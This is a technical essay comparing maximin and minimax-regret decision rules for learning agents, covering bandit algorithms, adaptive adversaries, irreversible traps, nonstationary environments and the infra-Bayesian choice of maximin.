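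Alvarez and Ferrando assume that the unrecorded symptom has no direct effect on later visits, which makes the sets rectangular. A planner can then start with the final outcomes and work backwards. If $W_{t+1}(s')$ is the best guarantee from state $s'$ at the next visit, the best guarantee now is

$$W_t(s)=\max_a\ \min_{q\in Q_t(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,W_{t+1}(s')$$

Each step is a small problem about one state and one treatment. In an invented example with two visits, Alvarez and Ferrando consider patients who start with a medium level of a harmful biomarker, and score their final condition from 0 to 1. Maximin selects intensive treatment at the first visit, although the recorded average score is higher for standard treatment (0.683 against 0.615). Only 30 per cent of these patients had standard treatment, so the records give little evidence of how it would have worked for the rest. In the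 worst case, standard treatment averages 0.485 and intensive treatment 0.551. As in the bandit problems, maximin favours the option with the better-known results.

This method doesn't work for minimax regret because, as Alvarez and Ferrando explain, the regret of one treatment rule depends on the value of every other rule. Regret is high when the agent's own path goes badly and the comparator's goes well, and the worst case has to produce both with the same probabilities. The agent therefore can't solve one branch without knowing about the rest. In the booking example, it couldn't choose correctly between A and B tomorrow without remembering C.

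A second example in the same paper, about HIV treatment, shows why finding each rule's worst case separately isn't enough. The average count of a type of immune cell lies between 140.1 and 156.4 if every patient gets treatment at both visits, and between 93.7 and 109.8 if nobody gets any. Subtracting opposite ends of these ranges puts the benefit of treatment between 30.3 and 62.8. Each of these extremes combines the worst case for one rule with the best case for the other, and a single set of probabilities may not produce both, so Alvarez and Ferrando don't claim that either extreme is attainable. Regret is also a difference between outcomes, so a planner who calculates it from separate extremes may overstate it.

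UCB and EXP3 avoid this problem because they never compute the exact minimax-regret policy. Each follows a simple rule that the designer fixes before the first round, with a proven bound on its regret over the whole horizon. The agent updates its estimates as rewards come in but never recalculates its maximum regret partway through, so it has no reason to abandon its plan.

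## Opponents that react and actions that cannot be undone

EXP3's guarantee covers any table of rewards that is fixed before play begins. An environment of this kind is called an oblivious adversary, because its rewards don't depend on the agent's earlier actions. But many real environments react to what the agent does, as when a rival firm responds to a price cut or a patient's body builds up resistance to a drug. An adaptive adversary is an environment whose rewards can depend on the agent's past actions as well as its present one.

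### Regret against an opponent that reacts

Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The opponent cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the agent's previous move.

| Policy | Total reward | Regret, opponent's moves held fixed | Regret, opponent reacts |
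|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Always defect | 20.8 | 0 | 39.2 |

Both regret columns compare the agent with the best constant action. The first column shows the regret that EXP3 keeps low, which is how much more the best constant action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. An agent that always cooperated faced 100 cooperative moves, and defecting against all of them would have earned 100. But the opponent would not have kept cooperating with an agent that defected.

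Write $r_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)$ for the reward in round $t$ after the actions $I_1,\dots,I_t$. Standard regret is

$$\max_y\ \mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T\big[r_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1},y)-r_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)\big]$$

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, interpret the first term as describing an impossible situation in which the adversary responds to the agent's real actions while the agent secretly plays something else. They also point out that an agent can lower this kind of regret by making the alternatives look bad. If some action always leads the adversary to give zero reward for every choice in the next round, an agent that repeats it forever has almost no regret but also almost no reward.

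They propose policy regret instead, which lets the adversary react to the comparator too:

$$\max_y\ \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(y,\dots,y)-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)$$

Savage's regret, as defined at the start, is already of this kind, because that definition treats an environment as a full description of how the world responds to the agent. The two versions of regret are equal for EXP3's tables only because the entries in a table don't change in response to the agent's actions.

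Against the copying opponent, minimizing one version of regret conflicts with minimizing the other. Defecting earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating in any round, whatever the opponent's move, so each act of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to standard regret. Arora and colleagues quote a regret bound of $\sqrt{7TK\ln K}$ for EXP3 against adaptive adversaries, or about 312 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. EXP3 can therefore cooperate in at most about 1,560 of those rounds on average, which means that its low standard regret requires it to learn to defect.

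According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), standard regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. This claim seems slightly too strong, because low standard regret still secures the maximin value of the one-round game, which here is 0.2, although an agent that cooperated would have earned 0.6.

### What bounded memory makes possible

No agent can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that identifies the action the agent is most likely to choose in the first round. If the agent chooses that action, its reward is 0 in every later round, and otherwise it is 1. With two actions, the agent loses all later reward with probability at least one half, so its expected policy regret is about $T/2$ or more. Its standard regret is zero because its later actions don't affect the reward.

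*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses the same construction for longer games, with an opponent that reacts only to the policy the agent uses in the first episode. After that episode, the agent could do better only if it had started with a different policy, and it can't undo that choice.

An adversary can also exploit a particular algorithm. Suppose it copies EXP3's calculations and gives each arm a loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently assigns to it. The more probable arm then has the higher loss, so the probabilities drift back towards equality. With two arms, an agent using EXP3 loses about half a point per round. An agent that kept pulling one arm would do much better, because the copied calculation would keep lowering that arm's probability, and therefore its loss.

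These examples depend on an adversary with unlimited memory, but many environments react only to the last few actions. The copying opponent has a memory of one round, as does a market that charges a fee for switching options. If the adversary remembers at most $m$ rounds, Arora and colleagues show that a simple change to EXP3 is enough. The agent plays each chosen action for a batch of $\tau > m$ rounds, then gives EXP3 the average result as if it came from a single round. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the agent sees what it would earn by playing that action permanently.

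With batches of ten, the agent in the prisoner's dilemma gets the following averages:

| Previous batch | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Defected | 0.54 | 0.20 |

Cooperation now looks better by at least 0.32 whatever the agent did before, so EXP3 learns to cooperate.

If $R(J)$ bounds the algorithm's standard regret over $J$ rounds, its policy regret in batches is at most

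$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

The first term grows with the batch length because longer batches give the agent fewer decisions to learn from. The second covers the opening rounds of each batch, when the adversary still remembers the previous action, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. For two actions, 10,000 rounds and a memory of one round, batches of about 16 rounds give the lowest bound, about 1,890. Over a million rounds the lowest bound is about 40,000, or 0.04 per round, compared with 0.19 per round over 10,000 rounds. Policy regret therefore grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for standard regret with an oblivious adversary.

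Arora and colleagues connect this result with earlier work by Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter, who proved that an agent can learn in the long run if its environment lets it recover quickly from mistakes. An environment with a short memory is one example of such an environment.

### A lock with changing wiring

Learning can be impractical even when the agent gets a fresh start after every attempt. In a Markov decision process, the agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. If the agent plays $N$ episodes of $H$ steps from the same starting point and the transition probabilities stay the same, known algorithms achieve sublinear regret even when an adversary chooses the rewards. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that this guarantee fails when the transition probabilities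 may change between episodes.

Their construction works like a combination lock. The agent climbs a building with 20 floors and two rooms on each floor, labelled 0 and 1. One room on each floor is good and the other is bad. In the good room, one of two buttons takes the agent to the good room on the next floor, and the other takes it to the bad one. In the bad room, both buttons lead to the next bad room. At the top, the agent gets a reward with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ if it arrives in the good room and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ otherwise.

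A fixed secret string of 20 bits determines the right buttons. Before every episode, the adversary tosses a coin for each floor to decide which room is good. The right button on each floor matches the secret bit if the good room has label 0, and is the opposite button if it has label 1.

The comparator is a single policy that presses the right button in every good room, however the coins fall. Someone who knew the secret could write it down. The agent learns nothing from the rooms it passes through, because their labels look like coin tosses whether or not it is on the good path. Only the reward at the top is informative, and that reward depends on pressing every button correctly.

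With 20 floors there are $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. The agent is in effect playing a bandit with a million arms, and the lower bound for bandits gives a regret of at least order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H N},\ N\right\}$$

Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes until the agent has played on the order of a million, and each extra floor doubles that number. If the wiring never changed, the agent could study each floor separately and would have only 80 combinations of floor, room and button to learn.

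The adversary in this proof doesn't react to the agent, since it could toss all its coins before the first episode. The difficulty comes from limited feedback, as it did in the ordinary bandit. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, show that regret is exponential in the number of steps only when the agent sees just the transitions it experiences. If the agent saw the full transition function and the reward for every action in every state after each episode, its regret could be of order $\sqrt{H^3SN\ln A}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Even then, they note, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in general.

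### Easier versions of the problem

The lock is a worst case, and several known conditions rule it out. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) gives regret bounds for changing transitions when the adversary is oblivious and the process mixes, meaning that the effect of an earlier state soon fades. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt T+C$, where $C$ measures how far the adversary distorts the transitions in total. The bound is useful when distortions are small or rare. But if one step is completely unreliable in every episode, $C$ grows linearly with $T$, so the bound no longer guarantees sublinear regret.

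Schlisselberg and colleagues study the case where only $\Lambda$ of the $H$ steps are adversarial, as in a communication network with one vulnerable router or a robot whose route is predictable except at a few obstacles. Regret is then exponential in $\Lambda$ rather than in $H$. When the adversarial steps are consecutive and the comparator chooses its action from the current state alone, the bound is roughly $H\sqrt{NS^3A^{\Lambda+1}}$. With two actions and two adversarial steps out of 20, the exponential factor under the square root is 8 instead of about a million.

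The agent doesn't need to know which steps are vulnerable. It can keep one copy of the learning algorithm for each possible set of vulnerable steps and use EXP3 to choose among the copies, although its regret then grows as $N^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt N$.

Tian and colleagues instead use a weaker standard, the maximin value of the game, and give an algorithm whose shortfall grows no faster than $N^{2/3}$ apart from logarithmic factors. The lock does not prevent an agent from meeting this standard. An opponent that controls the wiring can always send the agent to a bad room, so the most anyone can guarantee is the lower reward, and every policy earns at least that. The weaker standard is achievable partly because it requires so little in cases like this one.

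### Heaven or hell

In the lock problem, an agent that presses the wrong button can try again in the next episode. A trap is an action whose bad consequences cannot be undone. For example, suppose an agent chooses left or right once, in one of two environments. In the first, every later round gives a reward of 1 if the agent chose left and 0 if it chose right. In the second, the rewards are swapped.

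The agent has no information when it chooses. If it goes left with probability $p$, its regret is about $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and $pT$ in the second. The larger of these is at least $T/2$ for any policy and any horizon. Later observations can't help because the agent has no decisions left to make.

Maximin and minimax regret both recommend a coin toss here, since the best attainable reward is the same in both environments. The agent's worst-case reward is also the same under both criteria. Sublinear regret is impossible if both environments are on the list, so any theorem that guarantees it must exclude such pairs. A common assumption is that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can reach any state from any other by following some policy. After a mistake, the agent then loses the time it takes to get back, which matters less as the horizon grows.

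That assumption is reasonable for a program choosing advertisements, but not for a surgeon or a pilot.

### A door that opens one way

The two rules disagree when one of the options is known to be safe. Suppose the agent gets 0.3 per round as long as it stays where it is. It can also go through a door, after which it will get either 1 or 0 per round for ever. It can't look through the door first or come back.

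| Policy | Average reward, bad door | Average reward, good door | Lowest average | Largest regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Go in at once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

A maximin agent stays out. A minimax-regret agent that can't randomise prefers going in at once to never going in. If it can randomise and goes in at the start with probability $q$, its expected regret per round is $0.3q$ if the door is bad and $0.7(1-q)$ if it is good. Both equal 0.21 at $q=0.7$, which minimises the larger of the two. The agent therefore goes in with probability 0.7, even though it knows nothing about the door and can't undo the step.

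This resembles the earlier bandit in which an unknown arm gave either 0.9 or 0.1, but here a bad choice loses 0.3 in every remaining round. In the earlier bandit, a bad trial lost 0.4 only once, and a longer horizon made that loss negligible. Here the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain, and every policy has a regret of at least $0.21T$ in one of the two cases.

Now suppose the bad door leads to −1,000 per round. The two regrets become $1000.3q$ and $0.7(1-q)$, and $q$ falls to about 0.0007. In general, if the safe reward is $s$ and the door leads to $g$ or $b$, with $b<s<g$, the odds of going in are

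$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{g-s}{s-b}$$

So a minimax-regret agent becomes less likely to take an irreversible gamble as the bad outcome gets worse, but it never rules the gamble out. Its expected loss behind the bad door doesn't shrink either. A probability of 0.0007 multiplied by a loss of 1,000.3 is about 0.7 per round, roughly the gain it would miss by staying out. A large enough prize also reverses the decision. If the good door led to a million per round, the agent would go in with probability 0.999, even though the bad door still led to −1,000.

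Even the small probability of entering is less reassuring than it seems, because the criterion also allows a policy that is certain to end behind the door. Regret depends only on the expected share of the rounds that the agent spends there, so the agent can replace the random choice with a delay. In the original example, staying out for the first 30 per cent of the rounds and then going in also limits regret to 0.21 per round. With a bad outcome of −1,000 and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the agent could wait until about the last seven rounds and then go in. Waiting would not reduce the harm in this way if it came all at once on entry.

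The bandit algorithms are even more reckless. UCB starts by pulling every arm once, so it goes through the door in one of its first two rounds. EXP3 starts by choosing each arm with probability one half, and every round on the safe arm lowers that arm's probability, because a reward of 0.3 counts as a loss of 0.7. The chance that it is still outside after ten rounds is less than one in a thousand. Its standard regret stays low anyway, because standard regret holds the agent's history fixed, and every action behind the bad door earns nothing. Only policy regret counts the 0.3 per round that the agent gave up by going in.

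Some knowledge of the odds would change the minimax-regret agent's choice. If it knew that the chance of a good door was between 1 in 10 and 1 in 5, it would stay out of the original door, because going in would lower its expected reward at every probability in that range. A maximin agent would go in only if every probability in its credal set were above 0.3, or above about 0.9993 if the bad door led to −1,000. The rules therefore differ most when the agent knows least, which is also when it has the most reason to ask someone who has seen what is behind the door.

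As in the earlier examples, a maximin agent would stay out even if the bad door led to 0.29 and the good one to a million. But maximin doesn't favour inaction as such. If staying out might mean −1 per round for ever, and the door led to nothing worse than 0, the agent would go in.

### When the world changes after the agent has learned

An agent can also do worse because it has learned too well. In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) study an investor who decides each day how much of an asset to hold. The asset's daily return is normally distributed around an average, called the drift, that the investor doesn't know. Prices reveal the returns whether or not the investor holds the asset, so the investor doesn't need to explore and only has to decide how to use the data.

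If the investor knew the drift $x$, the best position would be $x/(\lambda\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the returns and $\lambda$ measures the investor's risk aversion. A negative position is a bet that the price will fall. Under maximin, the investor takes the best position for whichever possible drift is closest to zero. If zero is possible, the investor never takes a position, whatever the returns have been. Mueller and colleagues consider this much too conservative, because even an investor who thinks a positive drift is more likely would stay out of the market.

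Mueller and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret investor does learn. As the horizon grows, the share of days on which this investor's position differs noticeably from the best one for the true drift goes to zero. The proof starts from a simple policy that estimates the drift by averaging past returns. That policy's regret grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. The minimax-regret policy must do at least as well in the worst case, which it could not if it often held the wrong position.

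The proof assumes that the drift never changes. Mueller and colleagues then tested a drift that changed halfway through ten years of trading days, from about +36 per cent a year to −16 per cent. They computed an approximate minimax-regret policy that could use both a full average of past returns and an estimate that gave more weight to recent ones. Its form allowed it to discount old data, but it had specialised in the first drift and failed to adapt to the second.

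A simplified calculation that leaves out random fluctuations shows why. An investor holds the right position for five years and then relies on the average of all returns so far. The drift turns negative after year five, but the average is still +10 per cent at the end of year ten and would take more than six further years to reach zero. On the utility scale that Mueller and colleagues use, this investor gains about 14.1 in the first five years and loses about 11.9 in the next five, for a total of 2.2. Someone who always knew the drift would total 16.8, and the maximin investor 0.

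The averaging investor has little regret against a fixed choice, because the best constant position over the ten years would also have earned about 2.2. As with the two arms that swapped rewards halfway through, the fixed comparator sets too low a standard.

The shift doesn't reduce maximin's guarantee, but only because its position never depended on past returns. The guarantee therefore holds for any sequence of drifts within the range considered possible. In this example the guarantee is worth nothing, and even the slow learner finished ahead of maximin, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer maximin here.

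Mueller and colleagues instead recommend training the policy in simulations where the hidden parameter occasionally changes. The policy then gives less weight to old observations, and its estimate always remains uncertain. They tested this on hedging, where a trader tries to offset the risk of a financial contract, and compared it with training in which the parameter was random but fixed within each simulation. When volatility shifted, the new method reduced their measure of risk from 16.42 to 14.94 in the most favourable case, but raised it from 5.42 to 5.93 in the least favourable case.

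They restrict the recommendation to problems in which the agent's actions don't affect what it observes. They point out that a robot in a new room should explore and become more certain over time.

A designer who prefers to keep minimax regret can add environments with changing parameters to the list of possible ones. The designer must then let the comparator change too and decide how often it can, as with EXP3.S.

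## Why infra-Bayesianism moved from minimax regret to maximin

A designer can add an environment to the agent's list only by describing it, and the real world is too complex to describe in full. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds that an agent can't hold a perfect model of a world that contains the agent itself. A Bayesian agent whose list leaves out the true environment can make serious errors. Suppose it assumes a sequence of tosses comes from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, when the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads it gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next eight tosses are all tails, and each later run misleads it for about twice as long as the one before.

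Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, to deal with this problem. Its hypotheses are credal sets instead of single environments. A hypothesis can specify one regularity, such as "every second toss is heads", and leave everything else to Knightian uncertainty. The agent's guarantee holds if the true environment lies anywhere in the set. Kosoy says in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022) that the idea of replacing a single distribution with a set comes from decision theorists and economists.

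Infra-Bayesian agents apply maximin to each hypothesis, but Kosoy's first version of the idea used minimax regret. She argued at the time that maximin could not guide a learner.

### Bayes-Savage agents

Kosoy's early proposal concerned several agents that learn about one another. Each agent's hypotheses are simpler than the agent itself, so two equally powerful agents can't include each other among their hypotheses. Kosoy therefore let a hypothesis be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis could require only that two bits differ, without assigning probabilities to 01 and 10.

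Her "Bayes-Savage" agents have a prior over such hypotheses. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the chance of a good state is between 0.1 and 0.5, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it is exactly 0.8. Averaging the two puts the chance between 0.45 and 0.65. The agent chooses the policy that minimizes its maximum regret over this combined set, where regret is measured against an agent that knows the true distribution. It settles the whole policy in advance so that it won't later break its plans.

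Kosoy used bandits to argue for minimax regret over maximin. If the credal set covers every bandit with stable arms, subject to a limit on extreme rewards, minimax regret makes the agent behave much like UCB. Maximin does not determine the agent's behaviour, because of the tie between policies described earlier. The argument is correct for an agent with one very broad credal set.

### The fallback to maximin

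In her next post on the subject, Kosoy used maximin after all, because the mathematics was considerably simpler and she expected maximin to be enough for the results she wanted about games, such as equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games. She hoped to extend the results to minimax regret later.

Kosoy also picked a setting where the objection from bandits doesn't arise. The agent forecasts a sequence that its actions can't influence, and it sees every outcome whatever it guessed, so it doesn't need to explore. She proved that if the true environment belongs to a credal set with positive prior probability, any shortfall between the agent's performance and the best it could guarantee for that set eventually goes to zero.

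David Matolcsi gives an example of such a guarantee in *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*. An agent guesses the bits of a sequence that has a 0 at every position divisible by a square larger than 1 and a 1 everywhere else, so every fourth bit is 0. Suppose all of a classical agent's hypotheses are finite-state machines, which generate bits from a limited memory. None of them is likely to produce this sequence for long, so the agent could have low regret under every hypothesis and still guess every bit wrong.

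An infra-Bayesian agent with the hypothesis "every fourth bit is 0" must guess at least a quarter of the bits correctly in the long run, even if nature can predict its guesses. If it did worse on this sequence, nature could choose the sequence, and the agent would fall short of what the hypothesis lets it guarantee. But the agent doesn't have to learn the pattern. About 61 per cent of the bits in this sequence are 1, so an agent that always guesses 1 beats the guarantee while getting every fourth bit wrong.

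Minimax regret and maximin give the same result in this task if the comparator knows the sequence, because it would then guess every bit correctly and the best attainable reward would be the same in every environment. The example therefore supports using credal sets, but not maximin in particular.

The rules do differ in a betting example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor who knows the answers and foresees the agent's bets chooses which question to ask. A winning bet gains $1.10 and a losing bet loses $1. A Bayesian who thinks the predictor's choice is unrelated to the answers will bet, and a hostile predictor can make it lose three times in four, for an average loss of $0.475 per bet. A maximin agent that considers every way the predictor could choose the question refuses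 to bet.

The same predictor could also be friendly and make the agent win three times in four, for an average gain of 0.575. A minimax-regret agent facing a single bet would therefore take it with probability about 0.55, and would lose about 0.26 on average if the predictor were hostile. Over many rounds, it could make a few bets to find out whether the predictor was friendly or hostile.

### How a maximin agent can still explore

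Later infra-Bayesian agents also act in environments where they have to explore. They can do so under maximin because they have a prior over several credal sets. If the agent gives hypothesis $C_i$ a prior probability of $w_i$, it chooses a policy that attains

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i w_i\ \min_{\mu\in C_i}\ \mathbb E_{e\sim\mu}V(\pi,e)$$

Suppose a known arm pays 0.5 every round for 100 rounds. Under one hypothesis, with prior probability $w$, the unknown arm always pays 0.9. Under the other, it can pay anything from 0 to 1 in any round. If the agent tries the unknown arm and leaves it permanently once it pays less than 0.9, it gains 40 under the first hypothesis and loses at most 0.5 under the second. Trying the arm therefore raises the weighted guarantee if $40w > 0.5(1-w)$, which holds when $w$ is above about 1.2 per cent. The combined credal set no longer includes an environment in which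 the arm is certain to be bad, so the earlier proof that the agent must freeze doesn't apply.

The prior also addresses part of a common objection. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* argues that under maximin, all of an agent's options look completely catastrophic, and it picks the least catastrophic one. Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. Some hypotheses limit how likely a disaster is, and the agent can learn that they hold.

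How much this helps depends on where the designer puts the uncertainty. Suppose working yields a reward of 10, or 0 if a meteor strikes, while saying goodbye to one's family yields 1 either way. If a single credal set includes a distribution under which the strike is certain, a maximin agent says goodbye. If the strike is instead a separate hypothesis with a prior probability of 1/2, working has a prior-weighted guarantee of 5, so the agent works. Kosoy's early objection to maximin therefore still applies within each credal set, and the agent explores only if its prior gives enough weight to hypotheses under which exploring is worthwhile.

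### Regret that no learner could avoid

Kosoy later gave a stronger reason for abandoning regret. She argued that Halpern and Leung's rule, which minimises weighted expected regret, works badly for learning. She considered the adversarial bandit the closest thing to learning under such a rule. But keeping the same kind of regret low in general decision processes takes far too much data, as in the example of the lock with changing wiring. Even in bandits, the usual guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't react to the agent.

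Both of those limits are real, but the claim about adversarial bandits is too narrow. An agent can achieve sublinear regret in bandits and in many decision processes when the environment is unknown but stable, as in Kosoy's example of an agent that behaves like UCB. Regret causes problems when a hypothesis lets nature choose again in every round, which infra-Bayesian hypotheses allow.

Suppose an agent knows that arm A pays 0.5 every round and that arm B pays either 0.3 or 0.6, with nature free to choose each time. If nature makes B pay 0.3 with probability 1/3, independently in each round, both arms pay 0.5 on average. Someone who knew the whole sequence of rewards would average about 0.567. Past rewards don't help the agent predict the next one, so its regret is at least $T/15$ over $T$ rounds under any policy, even though it already knows everything in its hypothesis. The best average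 reward it can guarantee under that hypothesis is 0.5 per round, and it has no shortfall against that benchmark if it plays A.

A weaker comparator, such as the best fixed arm, makes sublinear regret possible here. In the lock problem, however, even a single fixed policy was too strong a comparator. The argument therefore supports maximin as a learning standard when hypotheses are incomplete, but supports it much less when the environment is stable and the agent can describe it.

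Pathak, commenting on an introduction to the theory, suggested a way to keep ordinary regret. The agent would minimise its largest expected regret over a credal set of priors on fully specified environments. This is worst-case regret if the set contains every prior, and Bayesian regret if it contains only one. The reply was that this doesn't address the original problem, because the true environment still has to be among those the agent can specify.

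### Moving regret into the belief

Another of Kosoy's arguments is that a designer gives up nothing by adopting maximin, because maximin can express a minimax-regret requirement. Let $\rho$ be the smallest value to which any policy can limit its largest regret. A policy satisfies minimax regret if, in every environment,

$$V(\pi,e)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',e)-\rho$$

The right-hand side is a minimum reward that depends on the environment, so the requirement fits maximin if the agent's belief can specify a higher minimum for some environments than for others.

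An ordinary credal set can't do this, because a distribution is either in it or not. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a more general kind of belief, in which each distribution has a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For each distribution, the agent multiplies its expected loss by the degree of membership, then minimises the largest product.

The first table, with a safe option worth 4 and a risky one worth 3 or 10, shows how the rewriting works. Let the loss be 10 minus the reward, divided by 10. The safe option then loses 0.6 in both states, while the risky one loses 0.7 in the bad state and nothing in the good one. Now give the good state a membership of 1 and the bad state a membership of 1/8. If the agent takes the risky option with probability $p$, its two weighted losses are

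$$\frac{0.6+0.1p}{8}\quad\text{and}\quad 0.6(1-p)$$

The larger of these is smallest at $p=6/7$, which is the minimax-regret choice. If both states had a membership of 1, the agent would play safe.

The mathematics is correct, but the 1/8 comes from the rewards, not from evidence about the bad state. If the risky option gave a reward of 1,000 in the good state, the bad state's membership would have to fall to 1/998, even though the agent had learned nothing about how likely that state was. Adding another option could also change the membership. The rewriting moves the regret into the belief, so the belief now depends on what else the agent could have done.

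*Knightian uncertainty* considers a similar imitation in the other direction, where Bayesian agents with strange priors can reproduce the choices of a maximin agent. The essay concludes that the strangeness of those priors reveals a fault in maximin. Whether or not that follows, one rule's ability to imitate another by using an odd belief doesn't show which rule an agent should use.

Kosoy also acknowledges that the framework puts few constraints on the agent, because the same method can express many other requirements, such as doing at least as well as some fixed policy in every environment. Kosoy regards the framework as a language for stating requirements, and thinks researchers must still prove which hypotheses an agent can learn and how much data it needs.

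The rewritten belief also has to change with the horizon, because the smallest achievable regret does. Kosoy notes this (in terms of how much the agent discounts the future) and thinks it is no problem for the basic theory. It could still be a problem for learning, because the usual definition of learning keeps the hypotheses fixed while the horizon grows.

### Mixing the best case with the worst

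An agent might avoid maximin's pessimism by giving some weight to the best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring an action $a$ by

$$H(a)=t\min_{\mu\in C}\mathbb E_\mu U(a)+(1-t)\max_{\mu\in C}\mathbb E_\mu U(a)$$

where $U(a)$ is the reward from the action and $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. Maximin is the case $t=1$. Kosoy showed that for any other $t$, a maximin agent with a different credal set makes a choice that is also best under Hurwicz's rule.

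To find that set, take the best action $a^*$ under Hurwicz's rule and the distribution $\mu^*$ in $C$ that is most favourable to it. Then replace every distribution $\mu$ in $C$ with the mixture $t\mu+(1-t)\mu^*$. The worst case for any action over the new set is

$$t\min_{\mu\in C}\mathbb E_\mu U(a)+(1-t)\mathbb E_{\mu^*}U(a)\ \le\ H(a)$$

because $\mu^*$ can't be better for an action than that action's own best case. For $a^*$ the two sides are equal, so no action has a better worst case than $a^*$. Any action that matches it must have a Hurwicz score at least as high, and so is also optimal under Hurwicz's rule.

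With $t=1/2$ and complete uncertainty about the state, the most favourable distribution makes the good state certain, so every distribution in the new set gives the good state a probability of at least 1/2. The risky option in the first table then has a worst-case value of 6.5, compared with 4 for the safe option, so a maximin agent takes the risky one.

A little optimism also makes the agent explore. In the 100-round bandit where the unknown arm always pays either 0.9 or 0.1, trying that arm once scores $49.6t+90(1-t)$, where $t$ is the weight on the worst case. This exceeds 50 when the weight on the best case is more than 1/101. The threshold for the probability of a good arm is the same, because the new credal set gives the good case at least that probability.

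This construction requires the agent to find the Hurwicz choice before it can build the belief that justifies it, which a general learning method would not require. The new belief also depends on the rewards. Kosoy argues that if the original prior favours simple hypotheses, the new one does too, provided that the reward function is simple and $t$ is not too small. A complicated reward function would bias the new prior. One reply was that the result supports Hurwicz's rule more than maximin. Kosoy answered that she meant only that someone who already accepts Hurwicz's rule can easily translate it into maximin. Neither claim settles the case of minimax regret, because Hurwicz's rule depends only on an action's own best and worst results.

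### Learnability as a test of decision rules

Kosoy's most distinctive argument asks which decision rules allow an agent to learn. Let $D(\pi,\Lambda)$ be the score that a rule gives to policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $\Lambda$. A class of hypotheses is learnable under the rule if there are policies $\pi_T$, one for each horizon, such that for every hypothesis in the class

$$\max_\pi D(\pi,\Lambda)-D(\pi_T,\Lambda)\ \to\ 0\quad\text{as } T\to\infty$$

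The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but in the long run it must score almost as well as if it did. Kosoy reports that this is possible under maximin for a broad class of finite hypotheses in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. The same class is learnable in this sense under Hurwicz's rule, and seems to be under any rule that gives a higher score when nature has more freedom. But such rules treat nature as a partner, and Kosoy finds them uninteresting.

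Other reasonable-looking rules fail. One is to take the worst case of each of two rewards separately and add the results. Suppose every pull produces a profit and a safety score, and arm B always gives 0.3 for each. Consider three hypotheses about arm A:

| Hypothesis about A | Possible results (profit, safety) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Safe | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.6 |
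| Unconstrained | (1, 0) or (0, 1), as nature chooses | 0 | 0.6 |

The agent must learn to play A if it always gives (1, 0), because the first hypothesis may be true, or if it always gives (0, 1), because the second may be. But under the third hypothesis nature could produce either pattern, and an agent that sees one can't tell that the other was possible. It would play A either way, so its worst profit and its worst safety score would both approach 0, whereas B would have scored 0.6.

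Maximin with a single reward avoids this problem because the score of a set is the score of its worst member. An agent that responds well to the pattern it sees loses nothing if it fails to notice that nature could have produced a different one.

Kosoy posed the open problem of whether any learnable rule exists other than Hurwicz's (which includes maximin as a special case) and those that reward nature's freedom. A new rule would allow a generalisation of infra-Bayesianism. A proof that none exists would give maximin a new kind of justification, since the axioms that decision theorists have used to characterise such rules don't involve learning.

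But such a proof would not rule out minimax regret. The problem covers rules whose score depends only on what happens under the chosen policy, specifically on the possible distributions over short stretches of actions and observations. Regret also depends on what would have happened under other policies. Suppose an agent always plays an arm with a reward of 0.5. Its actions and observations are the same whether the other arm's reward is 0.9 or 0.1, so any rule of Kosoy's kind assigns both cases the same score, but the regret is 0.4 per round in the first case and zero in the second.

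Minimizing regret can be expressed as a maximin problem in some settings with full feedback. If the agent sees what every action would have earned in a round, the designer can subtract the best of those rewards from the agent's own and apply maximin to the difference. In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees only the reward of the action it took, so the designer can't define the objective this way.

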